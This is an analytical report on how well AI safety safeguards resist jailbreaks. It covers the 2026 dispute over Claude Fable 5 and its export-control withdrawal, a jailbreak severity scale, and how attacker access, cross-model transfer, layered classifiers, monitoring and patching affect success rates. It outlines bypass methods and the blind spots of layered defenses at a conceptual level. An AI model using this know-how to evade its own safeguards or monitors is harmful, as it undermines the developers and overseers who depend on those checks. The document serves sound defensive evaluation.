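The testers have become more skilled, which makes results from different dates harder to compare. Davies says the red team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. The later model in the 40-fold comparison probably faced a better team than the earlier one, so the difference may understate how much the safeguards improved. For the same reason, the six-hour result reported in May 2026 does not show that progress had stopped since the seven-hour result, and the later test also concerned hacking rather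 than biology.

A fixed set of attacks avoids this problem. FAR.AI used the same toolkit on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 about two weeks apart. The expert attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Such comparisons will become less informative as developers train their safeguards on the published techniques, because a better score could then mean only that the model resists those particular attacks.

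## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic, the US government and outside security experts disagreed over whether a finding against Claude Fable 5 was a serious jailbreak, a trivial one or no jailbreak at all. Bounties and institutes define success before testing starts, but here the parties had to argue about it afterwards. The model was offline for more than two weeks.

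### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The company gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations under the name Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on its answers. If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

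Tests before the launch had given mixed results. An outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. But Anthropic wrote at launch that AISI had made progress toward one during a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing the model's system card, that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

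Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. Pliny posted screenshots and said the model had given useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

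Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it issued an export-control directive, a type of order normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Willison (2026), whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

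Anthropic had no obvious way to get the order lifted. Willison quotes Axios, which wrote that one option was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, but that perfect resistance may be impossible. In the end, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick that included some of the terms. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

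According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is closer to a static test result than an adaptive one. Anthropic also wrote that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, likewise attributes that assessment to Anthropic, not to the researchers.

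### Three readings of the Amazon report

The government's case is the hardest to assess because officials explained little of it publicly. Anthropic says the order contained no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. CNAS reports that the administration called the source a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

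This reasoning doesn't depend on what the Amazon researchers extracted. A foreign intelligence service has more time and money than they did, and might find something much worse. But the Amazon finding is weak evidence for that fear, because people find minor bypasses in nearly every model. Knowing how much effort the researchers needed would be more useful, but neither side seems to have published that.

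Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it mattered. When the company repeated the tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore classed the finding as a minor jailbreak that stayed within the safety margin.

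The demonstration of an exploit fits this account less well than the rest. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not stop. The list sorts vulnerability finding by difficulty and puts flaws that other models can already find in a low-risk group. It puts exploit development in a high-risk group that Anthropic expects to block. The safeguards therefore failed to stop something they were meant to stop under that list, even if the resulting code gave an attacker nothing new.

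Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, went further than Anthropic, calling what the researchers did ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass". Anthropic had sent her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. The code that Anthropic says demonstrates an exploit is probably one of the scripts that Moussouris describes as tests. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a script that checks whether a flaw is gone may have to trigger it.

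Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. She was half right. Anthropic blocked the technique but acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. After the model came back, she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows that the profession considered Fable 5's abilities useful but not unique. It is weak evidence about the finding itself because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the report. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, objected to the process and asked for clear rules and consistent standards.

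### Anthropic's forecast

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic called it "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It wrote in its June 12 statement that people will likely find them eventually. Its stated aim was to make such jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it could detect and stop an attack before anyone used it at scale.

Anthropic's admission that it thinks an eventual universal jailbreak is more likely than not deserves some weight, because a company has an incentive to sound confident about its own product. An outsider who starts from a lower probability needs a good reason. But the forecast doesn't specify a date or a budget, so it is almost no help in estimating whether a particular attacker will succeed.

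Anthropic also argued against the withdrawal on the grounds that no safeguards are perfect. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. That is probably true if the rule were applied literally, but it doesn't settle whether the government was right in this case, since officials might have thought that even a small gap was too risky in a model with these abilities.

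### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A finding gets a score on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if misused.
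- **Breadth** is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

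The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. The rater may raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, scoring ends and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to use the technique is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that produced the same behavior today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

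Rating a failure relative to what competing models can already do makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the ratings harder to use as a track record. As competing models improve, the same failure of the same safeguard gets a lower rating. A run of low ratings could therefore mean that safeguards had become stronger, or only that attackers had better alternatives.

The Amazon finding, by Anthropic's account of it, would presumably also be CJS-0. Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, and the axis that can end the scoring, added capability, is the one it had relied on in its own defense. Added capability is still reasonable to measure, but a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an obvious interest in finding that weaker models can do what the jailbroken model did.

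CNAS proposed its own four criteria and wants government agencies to apply them. Three roughly match parts of Anthropic's scale: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the output is and how many people could obtain the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's scale doesn't score depth separately, although depth would distinguish AISI's first result on Fable 5 from the one it reached days later.

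### Coding the case

Anyone compiling a track record has to count Fable 5 as broken or unbroken. The table applies six possible definitions of "broken" to what the parties had made public by June 30, 2026.

| What counts as a break | Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the model's trained refusals | Anthropic accepts that Pliny's approach did this | Broken |
| Any response that the classifiers should have blocked | Anthropic accepts that the Amazon technique got some | Broken |
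| Output of a kind that Anthropic classes as high-risk | Code demonstrating one exploit, which Moussouris regards as defensive | Disputed, probably broken |
| Harmful capability that attackers could not get elsewhere | None published; weaker models matched the Amazon results in Anthropic's tests | Unbroken |
| Universal jailbreak in single-turn conversations | AISI had a jailbreak within hours, but CNAS does not say how broad it was | Unclear |
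| Universal jailbreak on long agentic tasks | AISI had made progress toward one; Anthropic knew of none | Unbroken so far |

In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) used one of the weaker definitions when he wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". This is true of the Amazon technique if any bypass counts. FAR.AI's leaderboard showed no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, which would support recording the safeguard as unbroken. The subjects covered also matter. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used a definition of harm broad enough to include copyright infringement and financial advice, and found that the strongest automated attack succeeded on about 5% of requests to Fable 5.

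Any entry that lists a defense as "unbroken" should also give a date and a version. The public had access to the original Fable 5 for only three days before Anthropic withdrew it, and the model that returned in July had a different classifier. When Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, it was relying mostly on testing by experts, because very few attackers had had time to try.

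The base rate can change a lot depending on what counts as a break. Suppose we add Fable 5 to the six versions of Anthropic's weapons classifiers that have published results. Participants got at least some forbidden answers from all six, and attackers found universal jailbreaks for four. If any bypass counts, all seven were broken. If only universal jailbreaks count, and we accept Anthropic's account of Fable 5, four of seven were broken, or 57%. Someone who applied the stricter definition to the first six but counted Fable 5 as broken because of a headline would get five of seven, or 71%, which is wrong under either definition.

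## How much the attacker's access explains

Claude Fable 5's customers cannot read its parameters or see its classifiers' scores. The researchers who broke the image defenses could usually do both. A developer might therefore object that academic defenses fell because the attackers had access that nobody has to a deployed product. If so, the academic record is much weaker evidence against a new production safeguard.

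### What an attacker can measure

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use gradients to estimate the effects of small changes without testing each one, and can run the model privately as often as their hardware allows.

With scores alone, the attacker has to try each change but learns how close it came. For an image classifier, Fu and colleagues express this as a margin:

$$L(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{t\ne y} f_t(x)$$

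Here *f_y*(*x*) is the score of the label *y* that the classifier first gave the image, and the second term is the highest score of any other label. The margin drops below zero when the label changes, so an attacker can see progress in the shrinking margin well before the attack succeeds. Developers can hide this progress by distorting the scores, but Fu and colleagues point out that their own defense, which does this, makes no difference to an attacker who looks only at the final label.

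An attacker who sees only the final output can't see the margin, which is how close an attempt came to succeeding. An image classifier's final output is only a label. A language model's answer contains more information, because a partly useful reply shows partial progress and the wording of a refusal may suggest what caused it.

An attacker learns least when the system returns only "blocked" or "allowed". Nasr and colleagues note that an automated search can't measure progress from such a result, so it does little better than random guessing. If a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts, each reply carries about 0.011 bits of information on average, and the attacker would need almost 90 attempts to learn as much as one fair coin toss reveals.

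### Quotas, fees and bans

Customers also face limits unrelated to what they can see. *Fair ASR* (2026) lists quotas, rate limits, warnings and account suspensions on commercial services, and argues that tests with unlimited queries misrepresent real attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing techniques equal query budgets to reflect both the fees and the risk that repeated suspicious requests will expose the attacker.

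Some of these limits are weaker than they sound. Fees did little to protect Grok 4.5, since FAR.AI put the average cost of a universal jailbreak for it at $58. Identity checks work only if the developer can verify the relevant facts about a user, and in June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality.

An outsider may also not know how the safeguard works. In some of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense. Even a published design can take a lot of work to reconstruct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, reports that the researchers who attacked the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing the rebuilt versions.

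### Kerckhoffs's principle

One reason security researchers give the attacker so much knowledge dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. He wrote that the system must not require secrecy, so that it would cause no trouble if an enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that, in modern terms, security must depend entirely on the choice of keys, and designers should assume everything else is public.

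The principle still allows some secrets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* requires that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions. The parameters of a production classifier meet neither very well, because replacing them means training a new classifier and every reply reveals a little about its decision boundary.

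Testing against a knowledgeable attacker also has a practical advantage, because a defense that withstands every white-box attack will withstand every black-box attack within the same limits, but the reverse is false. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says white-box analysis is mainly for testing a system against the worst case. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

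They don't consider a defense more robust just because it slows an attack down. For example, they write that if an attack takes one second against one defense and ten seconds against another, the second defense is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a defense is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can defeat it in a day.

A developer estimating actual harm has good reason to count some of what these researchers leave out. Many people would abandon an attack if it took nine extra weeks, though nobody would over nine extra seconds. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues against relying on secrecy but still accepts that hiding a well-built system can make its flaws harder to find.

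*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a stronger case in network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't see gradients and the systems aren't built to take their queries. It cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. NIST describes a similar finding about a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, all apparently made with simple image edits.

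That sample excluded attacks that fooled the detector completely, since the detector would not have marked them as uncertain. Attackers also have little reason to learn advanced methods while simple ones work. These findings are good evidence of what attackers do now but weaker evidence of what they would do against a safeguard that stopped the simple methods.

The other problem with counting secrecy as protection is that secrets leak. Employees change jobs, thieves copy files, and attackers can build an imitation of a system from its replies. NIST mentions researchers who trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to evade the real one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that once the secret is out, the entire system's robustness is at risk. Any credit for secrecy should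 therefore shrink over time, and it should start small when the developer has published a classifier's design, as Anthropic has.

Secrecy also keeps away people who would have reported flaws. If few outsiders can study a safeguard, the lack of a public break is less reassuring.

### The same defense with different access

The best way to test the developer's objection is to compare attacks on the same defense by attackers with different levels of access. The language-model record contains a few such pairs of attacks, from Nasr and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, and the repeated tests of Circuit Breakers.

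| Defense | Attacker with less | Success rate | Attacker with more | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Saw scores | 98% | Saw parameters | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Did not see parameters | 100% | Saw parameters | 100% |
| MELON | Knew nothing about the defense | 76% | Knew its full design | 95% |
| Filter for unnatural text | Ignored the filter | 24% | Adapted to the filter | 76% |
| Rephrasing of incoming text | Ignored the defense | 8% | Adapted to the defense | 54% |

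Seeing the parameters made almost no difference against RPO and Circuit Breakers. Taking the design into account raised the attack success rate against the other three defenses by 19 to 52 percentage points. Five defenses are too few for a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that these attackers hardly need the parameters. Gradient attacks require them, but Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly. Google keeps the internals of its Model Armor filter private, yet adaptive search beat it 90% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same rate as for Protect AI's open detector.

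The attackers' one unusual advantage against the filters was seeing the confidence scores. A company can easily withhold those, so the automated results probably overstate how well the same search would do against a production classifier. But the human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' competition could only watch the agent and learn whether they had tricked it, and still produced 123 successful injections against the filters under the strictest setting.

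The objection is stronger for image classifiers, where gradients work very well. In *SoK*, a review of attacker knowledge in image research, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) confirm that information about the target model helps attackers greatly. But NIST reports that recent black-box methods can evade image classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. White-box access made the image defenses easier to break, but there is little reason to think most would have survived without it.

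### Attacks that carry over from other models

An attack developed on one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. Someone could develop an attack on an open model, with full access and no risk of a ban, and then try it on a closed one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks on image classifiers may be easier than researchers had thought.

How well an attack transfers between language models depends partly on how similar the models are. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 380 pairings of 20 open models. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, although strong jailbreaks sometimes transferred between dissimilar models too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public competition, found that models from the same developer tend to share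 weaknesses.

Jailbreaks prepared on open models vary widely in how often they work on closed ones. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), jailbreaks prepared on a small open model worked on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 2% and 71% of the time, depending on the method. *JailBound* (2026) found that transfer rates were lowest for closed systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, higher for Gemini models, and highest for several families of open models.

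The most detailed figures come from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They collected successful prompt injections from a competition with 464 participants and reran 2,679 of them on the 13 models in the competition and two others. Attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

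Keeping a model's parameters secret did not by itself protect it. Across the whole collection, 53% of attacks worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, and 51% worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, a closed one. Among other closed models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Practicing privately on a weak open model is therefore poor preparation for attacking the most robust closed models, but this seems to be because of how well developers trained those models, not because their parameters are secret.

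Participants could reuse ideas from one model on another during the competition, which may have inflated these transfer rates. Some attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, so a failed transfer may only mean that the attack was unreliable. The studies also measured transfer between models, which is weak evidence about transfer to a separate production classifier.

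### Success with little feedback

People have often broken defenses without seeing scores or parameters. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, participants saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and the result of each attempt, and together they beat every scenario. Li and colleagues' red teamers had only a chat window and usually beat the closed system Cygnet.

Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names from participants, who still broke all 13 models. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with attacks succeeding in 13 of 37 scenarios and on about 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts. But participants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find that out first, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

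Automated methods have also worked with little feedback. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated black-box attack had succeeded against two leading production classifiers. The attack used hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which were flagged.

### What limited access changes

Whether a jailbreak exists depends on how the system would respond to every input an attacker could send. Hiding the parameters changes none of those responses, so it doesn't lower the chance that a jailbreak exists. It does prevent attacks that require the parameters, such as stripping the trained refusals from a downloaded model. These attacks help explain why open-weight models break so much faster in AISI's tests, and they should not count against a closed system whose parameters are secure.

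Attackers found universal jailbreaks for four of the six versions of Anthropic's weapons classifiers that have published results. Bounty participants had no access to the parameters, though they knew the general design, at least in the first bounty. Restricted access alone is therefore almost no reason to lower the prior probability that a universal jailbreak exists.

Restricted access is a much better reason to doubt that a particular attacker will find a successful attack than to doubt that one exists. Nasr and colleagues' search usually needed fewer than 100 queries for its first success against a research defense. Participants in Anthropic's bounty on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system sent about 174,000 queries for every universal jailbreak they found. Access explains only part of that gap, because the bounty system was probably stronger and getting a model to answer eight weapons questions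 is harder than getting it to follow one planted instruction.

Security engineers have long been wary of relying on how much effort an attack takes. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts how Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder considered this effort, which they called "work factor", in a classic set of design rules from the 1970s. They thought it could describe guessing a random password but doubted that it applied to computers more generally, because attackers often found an indirect way in. A similar doubt applies to safeguards, because a developer can estimate the effort of trying known techniques at random but not how long a skilled person will take to think of a new one.

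Saltzer and Schroeder were also skeptical about keeping records of attacks that the system fails to block. Records are probably more useful for a hosted AI model, because every attempt passes through the developer's computers and thousands of flagged requests are hard to miss. The developer wouldn't see the same attempts on a downloaded model. The bounties can't show how many attackers would be stopped by the risk of being noticed, because their participants had permission to attack.

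## Whether layered, monitored and patched systems differ

Developers can also argue that the record of broken research defenses is weak evidence about their products because they layer their safeguards, monitor use and repair what fails. Anthropic has published the most about how such a system works, so its classifiers are the natural case for testing this argument.

### The design of Constitutional Classifiers

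Anthropic begins with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the system should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes large numbers of prompts and answers that fall under each rule. Anthropic translates some of these and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the results along with harmless questions from a contractor. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples before seeing any real attacks.

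On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the first system cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, although this was a static test. It added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic later replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single classifier that checks the whole exchange and cost 50% more to run.

Cunningham and colleagues brought the cost down with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses activations that the model has to compute anyway:

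$$p_t=\sigma\left(w^\top a_t+b\right)$$

Here *a_t* is the list of activations at word fragment *t*, and σ converts the sum into a probability of harm. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. It also averages the sum over 16 fragments, so that one odd word is unlikely to block a whole answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

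The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score weighted the probe at 55% and the stronger classifier at 45%. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

| Version | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
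| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38-point increase was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. In the table, which covers Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, refusals fell by only about a third. The average also hides differences between users, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

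### When layers help

Suppose a system has three layers, any of which can block an attack, and each misses 10% of attempts. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same attempt 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from a shared blind spot that covers 5% of attempts. With *k* layers, a miss rate *m* for each layer and a blind spot of size β, the joint miss rate is

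$$\beta+(1-\beta)\left(\frac{m-\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

With three layers, about 5% of attacks would succeed, fifty times the rate expected if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely change that. The 5% figure is too low for an attacker who has found the blind spot, because nearly all of that person's later attempts will succeed.

Layers are likely to miss the same attacks if they share training data, start from the same model or examine the same part of the conversation. The probe may reduce this overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teaming. The probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and adding the probe stopped more attacks than adding another separate classifier. But nobody had designed these old attacks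 to fool that combination, and the probe and the classifiers learned from similar data.

In a cascade, unlike the three layers in the example, the stronger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe failed to escalate 2% of attacks and the classifier missed 5% of the rest, the cascade would miss 6.9%, more than either part alone. Anthropic reduces this risk by escalating about 110 times as much traffic as it blocks. The cascade mainly saves money and avoids needless refusals, while the model's own refusal training adds a layer like those in the example.

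Stacked safeguards have also failed under adaptive attack. Each filter that Nasr and colleagues tested was a second layer around a model with its own safety training. Their results allow a rough check on whether the layers failed together because of shared blind spots. Adaptive search always succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense, so the 71% success rate with PIGuard added roughly measures how often attacks get past the filter alone. Against GPT-5 Mini without a filter, attacks succeeded 75% of the time. If GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard failed independently, attacks would get past both about 53% of the time, and the measured rate was 49%. For the other three filters, the same calculation predicts 68% to 71%, and the measured rates were 56% to 81%.

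These layers therefore failed more or less independently, but each was too weak for the combination to help much. PIGuard had stopped every static attack on Gemini, so a developer who multiplies miss rates from static tests will greatly underestimate the combined miss rate, even if the layers are independent. In 2025 FAR.AI researchers also defeated a pipeline of several safeguards with an attack designed for layered systems.

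Layers can still make a successful attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two jailbreaks of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Because accuracy differed so much between the two, they expect attackers to find jailbreaks that impair the model less.

### Scope, monitoring and bans

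Researchers often claim that their defenses stop every kind of harmful request. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which makes the company's case for its weapons safeguards, describes classifiers that cover only a few uses. Anthropic argues that few people therefore have a reason to break them, and it can exempt legitimate users after checking who they are.

The argument is weaker for hacking, because Fable 5's wide safety margin gives many skilled people an innocent reason to look for a way around the classifiers. They may then publish what they find.

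A company can also examine conversations after they end, using offline classifiers that can be larger and slower than the ones that run while a user waits. These classifiers can also compare requests, and Anthropic says some attacks become visible only across many of them. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days by default. But it is temporarily letting some business customers use Fable models without this retention while it introduces a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

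The bounties suggest that a search for a universal jailbreak would be easy to notice. Cunningham and colleagues included participants in their query totals only if more than 5% of their queries were refused, which is roughly 70 times the refusal rate for ordinary traffic under the older design. Against the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system, participants together triggered more than 8,600 refusals for every universal jailbreak they found. That figure includes refusals from participants who found none, so a successful attacker might trigger far fewer.

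Someone using a finished jailbreak is much harder to detect than someone searching for one. A finished jailbreak gets past the real-time classifiers by definition, so the developer has to rely on offline monitoring or a tip from outside. Someone who buys a jailbreak or copies it from a forum may never trigger the alarms that its inventor did. For this reason, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets.

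Banning accounts is hard to include in a red-teaming exercise, because testers who keep losing access spend less time looking for jailbreaks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the effect separately. The testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and that time is added to the testers' total for each ban. In an invented example, if a jailbreak took 30 hours and led to 20 bans, and a new account took five hours, the adjusted figure would be 130 hours. The paper describes a hypothetical developer, but the method would turn a vague claim about bans into one that others could check.

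### Broken often but seldom usable

Patching changes what a break means. If a research defense fails, the published version stays broken. A company can fix its system, and an attacker then has to find another way in. The share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is roughly

$$A=\frac{D+R}{G+D+R}$$

where *G* is the average number of days between a repair and the next jailbreak, *D* is the time the developer takes to notice it and *R* is the time to repair it. Suppose *G* is 40 days, *D* is two and *R* is three. People would break the system about eight times a year, but a jailbreak would work on only 11% of days. If the developer took 20 days to notice instead of two, there would be only about six breaks a year, yet a jailbreak would work on 37% of days. A count of breaks would rank the two systems in the wrong order.

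In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its weapons safeguards would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It assumed that a novice building a weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a repair would probably interrupt the project. It also thought an attacker was unlikely to find or buy a private jailbreak long before bounty hunters and red teamers discovered it.

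The assumption about time matters a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a complete plan in one short session and carry it out later without the model, and says its protection is weaker against such threats. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Rapid Response* that patching may be inadequate if a single answer, such as a working exploit, could cause serious harm.

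Peng and colleagues tested how well a filter can learn from one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy for training. Success rates then fell more than 240-fold for attacks of the same type and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Without the generated variations, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with them.

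Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty. Training the classifier on the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This result and that of Peng and colleagues show that a developer can quickly block attacks related to ones it has seen. The results don't show how long the repair would last against someone working to get around it, because the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, and Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks in advance. They also warn that attackers who know about the method might find ways to exploit it.

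Patches can also hurt legitimate users. In Anthropic's test, false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless advanced biology would solve this, but a developer that patches often will have to keep correcting such side effects.

### How long detection and repair take

Repairs can be fast once a developer knows about a problem. Anthropic says it can build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one or two hours, although deployment may take days. It expects many adjustments to take one to ten days, but weeks or months if an attack exposes a more basic weakness. Its new classifier for the Amazon technique was ready within three weeks of Fable 5's launch.

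OpenAI's published repairs mostly concern agents. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined software flaws with an attack on the model behind ChatGPT Agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of the report. SecurityWeek describes another agent flaw that OpenAI learned of on June 4 and fixed on June 8. Ordinary software flaws like these are usually easier to repair than a classifier's blind spot, which may have no single faulty line of code.

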